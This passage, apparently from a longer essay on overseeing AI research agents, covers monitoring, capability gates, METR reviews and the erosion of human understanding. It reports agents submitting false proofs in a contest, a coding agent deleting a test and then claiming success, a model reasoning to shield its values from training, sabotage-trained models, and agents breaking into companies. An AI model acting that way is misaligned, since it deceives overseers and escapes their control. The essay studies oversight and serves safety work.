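A person who checked once an hour, which would be diligent by ordinary office standards, would usually have come too late.

A model could have read every complaint within seconds. It could then have paused the contest and called a person, so it wouldn't have needed the authority to decide who had cheated. If the alarm had been false, a ten-minute pause would have lost only about 17 hours of work across all the agents. Even a crude alarm that tracked how fast problems were being solved, without checking the mathematics, might have worked. The agents' rate suddenly rose from 0.65 problems a minute to 1.26, although the remaining problems presumably included most of the hard ones.

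The delay also made the cheating worse. Some agents saw the false proofs accepted and concluded that the threat of punishment was a bluff. Others gave up honest work after cheaters repeatedly beat them to a solution. Agents that would have followed a rule may stop if they see no enforcement for half an hour.

This was one simulation, with a model that Google has since replaced, and the contest rewarded speed more directly than most research does. Nothing outside the simulation was harmed, but in a lab, other agents might have spent the half hour building on the false results, and someone would then have had to trace all of that work. Clark draws the fairly hopeful lesson that labs should give agents good official channels for talking to each other, because a lab can monitor a channel that it provides.

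### What people still have to interpret

Most monitoring work is too fast or too large in scale for people to do. People are still needed when an agent's actions are known but it is unclear how to interpret them.

In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) had a model judge 8,600 real coding sessions, some from a public collection and some from Transluce, where Zhang works. In one session, an agent was supposed to convert a set of tests to a new format. It couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted that test and announced with a green tick that the tests were converted. The agent mentioned the deletion openly in its reasoning. Someone might call the announcement a lie, or a careless summary of mostly finished work.

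Zhang counts it as overselling success. Severe cases made up 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own. The judge also marks verdicts that were a "tough call", so people know which ones are most useful to read. Claude had drafted the judge's rules from a description and some examples, and the researchers had corrected the draft by hand. This seems a good division of labour, since people settle the rules once and the model applies them thousands of times.

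Monitoring works less well when nobody has yet decided what counts as a violation. For example, a model in training might believe that one answer is right but that training will reward another. It reasons that giving the rewarded answer would keep its honesty from being trained away. It then appears to dismiss this thought, but gives the rewarded answer anyway.

This can be read in at least three ways. The model may have protected a value from its own training, which would be worrying even though the value was good, because a model could protect a bad value in the same way. It may really have dismissed the idea and given the answer that would score well, which is a more ordinary fault. Or the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. If the model was right about the answer, the training was also rewarding a mistake, and the lab should look for others like it.

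A monitor could easily flag such a case, for instance with a rule that detects reasoning about the effects of training, and could search millions of other training records for similar ones. People would still have to decide how seriously to take it. They could then build a test for whether models protect their goals from training, so that the lab no longer has to find such cases by chance. A monitor from the same model family might help design that test, but it might also treat the reasoning as normal.

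People may also notice things that automated auditors miss. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained three models to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data, and then audited them as it would before a release. The automated auditor alone found one, while the full process, with human help, found all three. Three models are far too few to estimate a reliable detection rate, and a pre-release audit differs from monitoring daily work, but the result is still a reason to keep people involved for now.

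The number of unclear cases will grow with the number of agents. If OpenAI's alerts increased eightfold, as merged code per engineer did at Anthropic, reviewing them would take about 184 hours a week, or not quite five full-time reviewers. A lab can afford to hire them, but the danger is that it keeps the team at one person and makes the filters stricter until only 46 cases a week get through. That person would keep up with the remaining cases, but the lab would have no record of what it had stopped reviewing.

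### What could make monitoring harder

Monitoring works as well as it does today partly because of how current models happen to be built. For *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, universities and nonprofits about how this could change. They identify more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Each is uncertain, but together they make a decline likely unless labs act.

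A model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before it answers or acts, is currently the most informative thing a monitor can read. In the invented case of the model that reasoned about its own honesty, a monitor that couldn't read the reasoning would see only an expected answer. Future models may do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read, or write text that reflects it less well. The experts disagree about whether such designs will become dominant.

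Without the reasoning, monitors would have to rely on actions alone. Taylor and colleagues regard this as a minimum that works where harmful actions are obvious. A monitor can see that an agent is deleting a database without reading its reasoning. But an agent that chooses a slightly unsuitable comparison for an experiment looks the same whether it made a mistake or wanted a particular result.

Agents' memory could also become harder to monitor. Agents now keep notes and exchange messages in ordinary text, so a monitor can read what one session passes to the next. Later systems might store memories as lists of numbers, or keep learning while people use them. A model's behavior could then change within days of a lab examining it, with no readable record of why.

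Researchers can also look for warning signs in the numerical activity inside a model. Simple versions are starting to appear in some products, but the more advanced methods are not yet ready for safety-critical decisions. Another approach trains models to be more forthcoming about their own misconduct. Many of the experts think this approach could become very important, but it is at an early stage and may not carry over from training to real use.

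These are experts' judgements about the period before AI research is fully automated, and nobody has measured how fast the decline will be. Taylor is fairly relaxed about the present, describing it as "Not great, not terrible." A lab could track part of the change by running its monitor on the same planted cases with and without the agents' reasoning. If the monitor catches 90% with the reasoning and 60% without it, the reasoning helps a great deal. If the first figure falls towards the second from one model to the next, the lab is losing its best source of information and should find out why before giving the agents more freedom.

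### Monitors that were switched off

Better monitors help only where labs use them. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of GovAI warns that labs run new models internally before putting safeguards in place. Both leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, have acknowledged such gaps. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off, and its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing. Anthropic's models broke into three companies while running without the monitoring used on its public versions.

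Labs can have a legitimate reason to switch off some safeguards. For example, a lab that wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack has to stop the model from refusing. But it can still have another model watch the test and cut the connection if something unexpected happens. Live monitoring is especially useful in tests where the model is free to attack.

Labs can also lose their monitoring by accident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against dangerous biology questions did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping, so anyone investigating would have had to go back to the raw transcripts.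 A lab may have good reasons to let certain people past a filter, but it rarely has a reason not to record it when they do, so blocking and record-keeping should have separate switches.

The gaps affect agents too. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on the company's August 2026 risk report, lists an instance in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Searching the logs later only partly solves the problem. Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to read agents' logs "super, super unreliable". OpenAI disclosed another escape in September, after which it paused training for the second time in three months.

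Even an excellent monitor can't catch misconduct in work it doesn't cover. If a monitor covers 80% of the agents' work and catches 90% of the misconduct there, it catches 72% overall, assuming misconduct is equally common everywhere. The share is lower if the unmonitored agents have the widest access, as they may well when researchers switch off safeguards to get difficult work done. Gaps in coverage are much easier to find than a monitor's mistakes, because a program can compare the list of running agents with the list of monitored ones every minute and suspend any agent that isn't monitored.

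## Capability gates: deciding when a model may be trained, used or released

A capability gate is a rule that bars a lab from training a model further, using it internally or releasing it until the lab has certain evidence. Gates apply earlier than monitoring, which deals with trouble while a model is at work. A gate has four parts: a threshold, such as the ability to break into well-protected computers; evidence about whether a model has reached it; someone who decides; and a consequence, such as a pause or stronger security.

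The table shows one gate of this kind from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and one from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Part | OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks | Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step | AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled its pace, plausibly because of automation |
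| Evidence | Tests of the model's hacking ability | Measures of progress over time, and a judgement about what caused the speed-up |
| Decider | The company's leadership, after advice from an internal safety group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy |
| Consequence | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Logs of all critical development work, stronger security, alignment tests, outside review |

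Doubling the pace of progress is a higher bar than doubling researchers' output. Suppose that in a normal year a lab triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, the lab would make two years' gains in one year, which is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic also compares the new pace with the fastest one it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much.

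A lab should write down how it will respond to a model that crosses a capability threshold before it has such a model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of the April 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical capabilities. OpenAI had a general rule that Critical systems need safeguards during development, but much of the detail was missing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when it had a model near the threshold.

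Reaching Anthropic's threshold would lead the company to log and check more, but would not automatically stop anything. The company promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example if it clearly leads and no competitor will soon have a similar model. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that promise because a lab that pauses alone may just let the least careful developers set the pace.

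### Why a release gate comes too late

Suppose a lab finishes a model on March 1, starts using it in its research agents a week later, and plans to release it on June 1 after thorough tests. By then, the model will have worked on its successor for 12 weeks. If the tests show that it tends to hide failed experiments, the lab can cancel the release, but the model's work will already be in the successor's training code, data and evaluations.

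A release gate suits dangers that come from customers, such as someone asking for help with a weapon. It does little about what a model does with the lab's own computers. A lab that uses agents for research therefore needs separate gates for three decisions:

| Gate | Main danger | What the lab should be able to show | Cost of keeping it closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training | The model does harm from inside its training environment, or learns something dangerous | The environment contains it, monitors work, and its behaviour so far is acceptable | Idle machines, unless other work can use them |
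| Internal use | The model damages systems or distorts the research behind its successor | It behaves well with real access, and the lab can check its work | Researchers have to keep using the older model |
| Release | Misuse, and failures among millions of users | Safeguards hold up against determined users | Lost revenue, and benefits that arrive later |

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, makes a similar division. During research, the company keeps models in isolated environments. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. Its safeguards for release focus on misuse and misalignment at scale.

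OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning may continue. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls safety cases a goal to work towards, partly because each new level of ability can bring behaviour that nobody predicted.

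Anthropic's rules for internal use are closer to a reporting deadline than a gate. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The rule does not stop the company from using the model during that time. If the new model ran all of the roughly 30,000 agents on the company's main internal platform, they would work a combined 21.6 million hours in those 30 days. Anthropic's full risk reports, published every three to six months, also review whether earlier decisions to use models internally still seem reasonable.

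Internal models are also evidence of how fast AI is progressing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump, but that the acceleration is much harder to dismiss once unreleased models are included. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.) An evaluator who sees a model only shortly before release learns what the lab could do some months earlier. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that avoided this delay, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time.

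The law sets deadlines mainly for incidents and releases. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and from January 2027 New York will require them to do so within 72 hours. In October 2026, Lawfare described a nominally voluntary federal arrangement that lets the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. None of these deadlines requires a lab to wait before using a new model for research.

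European law relies partly on the amount of computing power used in training, which a lab knows before a run begins. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's duties under that law, while OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on compute thresholds. Compute is easier to measure than ability, but it becomes a poorer guide to ability as algorithms improve.

### OpenAI's summer of 2026

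OpenAI closed two gates within three weeks, the first after an incident and the second because of a capability. On July 20, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service in which models in training run code, and soon restored it with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, while staff strengthened the research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), teams reviewed the paused work one workload at a time to decide what could safely resume.

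On August 7, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It restricted Astra to higher-security environments and began to monitor all use of the model with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber concerns. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that the model met the Critical threshold.

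OpenAI therefore restricted the model 25 days before it confirmed that the model could break into well-protected systems. Restricting it first seems right, because a false alarm would only have made work on one model less convenient for a few weeks, while waiting would have left a model with that ability behind weaker safeguards for the same period.

The restrictions were expensive. By August 18, many Astra workloads were still waiting for the new environments, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. The company reported great cost and delays but gave no total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

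Yet the lab as a whole hardly trained less, because other models took up about 85% of the computing freed by Astra's 59.2% drop. This raised computing for the other models by 17.2%. OpenAI did not publish absolute amounts, but these percentages are enough to work out the shares. If Astra had a share *a* of the total, then

0.85 × 0.592 × a = 0.172 × (1 − a)

which gives about 25%.

| Computing for reinforcement learning | Before August 7 | The week after |
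|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100.0 | 97.7 |

The total fell by little more than 2%. One week is a short period, and the figures cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. The baseline was also unusual, because most of the Astra computing before August 7 had gone into testing safety improvements. But the direction is what one would expect, because computing power is expensive and researchers whose project has to wait will find another use for it.

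So a gate on one model can contain that model without slowing the lab much. A training method discovered on an unrestricted model may later work on the restricted one too, so part of the pause may only change where progress happens. To slow progress overall, a gate would have to cover how the lab uses the computers freed by the pause. OpenAI suggests discussing this, and one answer is to give safety work priority, as OpenAI did when it moved Astra's safety and alignment work to the secure environments before other work. A rule could reserve the freed computers for such work, although someone would have to check that they were used for it.

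The same week also showed the limits of one company's gate. Anthropic had just published a 186-page report concluding that its most capable models needed no pause as long as its safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic might now release models on different timetables while both were preparing to go public.

### How long outside evidence takes

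Outsiders can make a gate more credible, because a lab has a stake in the answer. But they need time, and the models change while they work. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, then

growth = 2^(days / 110)

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's August report, which covered the models the company had on July 15:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since July 15 | Growth in time horizons since then |
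|---|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic published its report | 30 | 1.2-fold |
| October 20 | METR published its review of the section on misalignment | 97 | 1.8-fold |
| November 5 | METR published its review of the section on automated research | 113 | 2.0-fold |

In its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. By the time the review came out in November, the models were a full doubling behind the trend. The finding was still useful, but it came too late for a capability gate, which would have required it in July.

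Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. Two reviews appeared 67 and 83 days after publication. The earlier one, of Anthropic's February report, came out on May 8. METR (2026) found in that review that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, in part because it relied on a small staff survey and overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

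The longer assessment that METR carried out at the same time shows how the time was spent. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of models, mostly for data analysis.

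METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The published evidence is a combined index of benchmark scores, which grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

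The estimate is almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubling. Taken at face value, the confidence interval implies a roughly 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. People have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed it. Further benchmarks are unlikely to settle this soon, because the uncertainty about cause and baseline is larger than the gap between the two conclusions.

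A gate therefore needs a rule for conflicting evidence. The consequence could apply once the lab concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, or it could apply until the lab can show that the model hasn't. OpenAI in effect used the second rule for Astra. That rule produces more false alarms, but it also removes a lab's reason to delay an unwelcome conclusion. Anthropic has such a reason, because once it concludes that a model is past the threshold, outside review of its risk reports becomes compulsory whenever redactions would keep readers from judging the risk for themselves.

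### What redaction costs

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes forecasts, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Readers can see the conclusion and the benchmark index, but have to trust METR for the rest.

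Anthropic's report shows how a redaction can matter near a threshold. The public version described research as faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A reader of the public version would have concluded that the threshold was still some distance away.

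Anthropic's explanation is that the evidence could help other developers speed up. This is a serious reason to keep it from competitors, since publishing a lab's best methods could accelerate the race, but it doesn't justify keeping it from everyone. A regulator could read the full evidence without publishing it, and Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena it.

Another weakness of voluntary access is that the company can change its mind. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could also affect its future access to companies. Outsiders know how much evidence was missing only because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted important evidence, and used it.

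### Fitting the pace to the checks

If reviews take months and models improve in weeks, a lab or a government can try to shorten the reviews or delay the next step until they are finished. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes a legally required wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one, with mandatory risk assessments in addition to the evaluators inside the labs. He opposes a general pause.

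On the current trend, time horizons grow 1.5-fold in 60 days and 1.8-fold in 90. If a frontier model could do 27-hour tasks at the start of the wait and everyone else carried on as before, the frontier would reach about 39 hours after 60 days and 48 hours after 90.

The trend doesn't show how much a wait would slow a lab that observes it, because the lab can keep working with its older model. If the new model would make work on the successor *s* times as fast as the old one, the successor arrives late by

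delay = wait × (1 − 1 / s)

| How much faster work is with the new model | Delay from a 60-day wait | Delay from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 5 days | 8 days |
| 1.5 times | 20 days | 30 days |
| 3 times | 40 days | 60 days |

A wait of 60 or 90 days gives reviewers all of that time but sets the lab back by much less. The setback is largest when the new model is a large step up, which is also when the checks matter most. The formula assumes that the lab can switch models halfway through a project without trouble and that it doesn't find a way to use the new model's advice during the wait.

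The wait would help only if the checks could be finished within it. OpenAI needed 25 days to confirm its first suspicion about Astra. METR's work at Anthropic took 78 days, or 85 including the time to publication, so it would have overrun a 60-day wait and just fit within a 90-day one. But METR was studying the whole company. An evaluator who was already working inside the company and had the data ready could probably judge a single new model faster.

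A wait gives reviewers time to examine a new model, but agents would keep producing other work in the meantime. Cotra estimates that AI must make researchers about ten times as fast to double the pace of progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they must improve two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, this requires four to nine times as much labour, and somewhat more as the easy ideas run out. Greenblatt's formula, which Kwa used, gives only 3.5 times. If Cotra is right, reviewers who take 60 days would then face as much work as researchers used to produce in 600.

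In August 2026, Eli Lifland and colleagues proposed a related rule that would require a lab to wait before using a new model internally. Amodei's wait applies only to using a model to build the next one. A lag on all internal use is easier to verify, because an inspector only has to check whether the model is running outside its tests, not what it is working on. But it also delays useful internal work unrelated to AI research, including security.

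OpenAI prefers limits on ability to waits. As The Next Web reported in November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The suggested yardstick, from chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / typical probability the model gave to the token that actually came next

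A model that typically gives the right token a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a lab can measure it with little compute for any model, even during training. Unlike a set of tasks, perplexity also remains useful once models pass some level of capability.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objects that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that labs could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards reinforcement learning. The last objection seems the strongest, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at finishing tasks without making it better at predicting text. A lab at its perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models that way. OpenAI also had to pause reinforcement learning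 in July. Perplexity could still give early warning of a jump in capability if it were one of several measures. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

Pachocki, Kaplan and Amodei are among the 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies who have signed the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories want the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, adds in a personal comment that labs should start designing these tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

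### The case against waiting

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which is when regulation serves the companies it should control. Large labs can afford permanent evaluators and long reports, but a small competitor may not be able to, so rules that the largest labs help write could protect those labs from competition.

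The strength of this objection depends on which developers a rule covers. A wait that applies only to models much stronger than any before them slows the leaders and gives everyone else time to catch up. Requiring a licence of every developer would instead favour the leaders. Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work, but legislators would decide the details, and the largest companies have the most lobbyists to influence them.

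The objection from competition is harder to answer. A lab that pauses falls behind those that don't, and so may a country. A two-week pause loses little, because time horizons grow by only about 9% in that time. But over a 90-day pause, a rival that kept going would increase its models' time horizons by a factor of 1.8, and many labs would find that unacceptable.

Most supporters of waiting agree, which is why they want rules that bind all leading labs. Anthropic has promised to act more cautiously in some cases if it can be confident about what its competitors are doing, but warns that it will often lack the information to tell. Labs still need a way to verify what their competitors are doing, and in their statement, the employees ask for tools that could help. Until those tools exist, a government could at least impose the same wait on every lab in its territory. Ilya Sutskever, who heads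 the AI company Safe Superintelligence and signed the statement, thinks that slowing AI works only if it is done internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Waiting also delays benefits. OpenAI hopes automated research will help solve alignment, build defences against other AI systems and lower the cost of useful AI for everyone. If a new model would be a much better code reviewer or monitor than the old one, delaying all internal use leaves the lab with the weaker checker for longer. A rule could exempt such work, as OpenAI did in part when it gave safety work priority. But a safety exemption would give the model access to the lab's most sensitive systems before anyone has finished checking it, so the exemption would have to be narrow. For example, it could let the new model read code and flag problems but not change anything.

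The formula above gives a rough idea of how much waiting delays benefits to the public. If the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait delays the next generation by about 20 days. Whether that is too long depends on how likely the checks are to find something serious, which nobody can estimate well at present. The incidents of 2026 suggest that the chance isn't negligible.

### What AI can speed up

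Collecting and checking evidence takes up most of the time before a decision, and AI can do much of this work, including running tests, searching logs, analysing data and drafting the report. Suppose a gate takes 30 days: 20 for tests and analysis, nine for outside reviewers' questions, and one for the decision. If AI makes the tests and analysis five times as fast, the total falls to 14 days. Letting a model make the decision too would save at most one more day.

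Automating the decision would therefore gain little, and the reasons for having people choose what to measure apply here too. Most of the people who would suffer if a dangerous model got out have also never agreed to the risk, so they need someone they can hold responsible. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people still make the decision.

Accountable people can have poor incentives too. An executive whose company is about to sell shares has an interest in letting a model through the gate. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If the company's case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve. For other decisions, Anthropic only informs them afterwards. The policy also bars outside reviewers from having a financial interest in the company.

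AI could safely have more authority to close gates than to open them, because people can reverse a mistaken pause after losing some machine time, but may be unable to undo a gate opened by mistake. OpenAI's new monitoring system already works somewhat like this, although people still do the stopping. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, so work can stop before an investigation is finished. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. A lab could go further and let software make the pause itself.

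The harder problem is that AI increasingly produces the evidence people use to make these decisions. Anthropic's policy says that once models reach its threshold for automated research, they may do much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the results. It therefore recommends treating key evidence as potentially suspect. A lab could have a second team reproduce the few results that would change the decision, using another company's model or no model at all. If only five of a report's 200 results could change the decision, and each takes one person two days to reproduce, five people could reproduce them all in two days, well within even a 60-day wait.

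## Whether the people in charge must understand the work

Agents may produce most of the evidence for a decision, but a person still signs off on it. Approving the work means giving permission for it to go ahead. Being answerable for the work means having to explain why if it goes wrong, and bearing the consequences. Understanding the work means being able to say what it does, why the team did it that way and how it might fail.

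A manager who approves a training run is answerable for it but may not know what data it uses. The engineer who does know may have had no say in the decision. OpenAI is describing approval when it reports that people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy its systems. When Claude "leads" a task at Anthropic, a person has to approve the output but, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, need not understand it.

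### Is approval without understanding empty?

Bodkin and colleagues consider such approval meaningless. They start from a 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. A lab could follow the letter of this rule by having someone click a button every morning. The argument that the click is worthless has three premises:

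1. A lab requires approval in order to stop bad work.
2. Approval stops bad work only if the approver is less likely to approve bad work than good work.
3. An approver who doesn't understand the work can't tell the two apart.

The premise about likelihood is arithmetic. If someone approves 97% of the sound changes and 97% of the faulty ones, faulty changes are as common among those approved as among those submitted. The premise about purpose is incomplete, because people also use approval to decide what a lab should aim for. A chief executive can decide to spend next month's computing power on safety research without knowing how the training code works. The argument therefore applies only to approval meant as a check on quality.

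The premise that the people in charge must understand the work is the weakest. An executive at a drug company may approve a trial without being able to check the chemistry, but can still ask whether the chemists and statisticians agree and how the team's earlier trials turned out. The answers help separate good proposals from bad ones because other people in the company understand the work. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) calls this collective understanding, in which people with complementary knowledge can find and combine expertise, examine disagreements, and renew this ability as members leave or the evidence changes. But if all the experts have read only the AI agent's summary, an executive who consults three of them will get the same account from each.

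A programmer who never reads compiled code is a harder case. A compiler translates code into instructions for the processor. Often nobody in the company has read those instructions, yet the programmer's approval of the finished program still has value. Chan and colleagues use this comparison to explain how AI might improve oversight. Languages that hide the processor's instructions let people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. Compiler bugs are rare, though they can cause subtle problems. The programmer relies on the compiler's record rather than on anyone's understanding of its output.

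Instructions given to an agent usually leave more open than code given to a compiler. An agent told to "leave out failed runs" has to decide whether a run that stopped after 90% of its training has failed. That decision may change the result, and a person who reads only the request won't know that there was anything to decide.

So the premise should be only that someone responsible has to understand the choices agents made, unless the lab has good evidence that the agents make such choices well. For many kinds of code, a lab can get this evidence by planting defects and checking whether they are caught. It can't easily do the same for an argument that a model is safe, because it has no known correct answer to compare the argument with.

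### Signs that understanding is slipping

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam writes that researchers are "losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research that models drive. Bodkin and colleagues quote another line from the statement, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore", and roon has similarly remarked that people at OpenAI have stopped reading the code. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and they realise they no longer know what they have been doing. Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, wrote in July that Anthropic was moving towards a stage where Claude starts most agents and people "monitor by exception".

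These are a few people's impressions, and Selsam's appears in an argument that AI is becoming dangerous. Selsam also says that designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments remains a bottleneck, so people at OpenAI are evidently still thinking about the research. People can also understand code without reading it, if they learn what it does in some other way. But the impressions aren't isolated, since comments per line of code have also fallen in open-source AI projects.

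Experiments give better evidence about learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned software developers to learn Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once, with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers, and Trio was new to them. They wrote two features with it and then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The AI group finished coding about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily be chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors, the skill reviewers need most.

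Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants let it write everything, took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it. They took 24 minutes and scored 86%. The three ways of using AI that involved an effort to understand averaged 69%, about the same as coding by hand. The groups were tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious participants may have learned more however they used the assistant. The quiz came straight after the task, and the experiment tested learning something new rather than forgetting an old skill.

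*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this result with other trials, whose results differ. In trials with 1,222 people in total, AI help improved immediate performance but made later unaided work worse. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user ended up at about the 34th percentile of people who had worked without AI, compared with the 23rd in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. But Contractor and Reyes, who supervised the tests of 211 people, found that access to AI raised unaided scores to about the 61st percentile. Most of the gain lasted at least a week, and it was concentrated among people who had asked for explanations. AI help therefore doesn't inevitably reduce understanding. But labs have an incentive to hand over the whole task, because that is the quickest way to work until something breaks.

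### An old problem with automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, which leaves them less prepared to take over when it fails.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve many requests in a row stop paying attention, and over a longer period they lose the skills needed to recognise a mistake. A tired reviewer may only need a break, but one who has forgotten how to debug a training run needs practice, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. They also suggest that reviewers write down their own view before seeing the agent's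 recommendation.

They also warn of a feedback loop that could arise without anyone intending it. Companies often train models on people's approval. If tired reviewers tend to approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will reward such summaries. The next model then writes more of them, and reviewers have even less reason to look closely.

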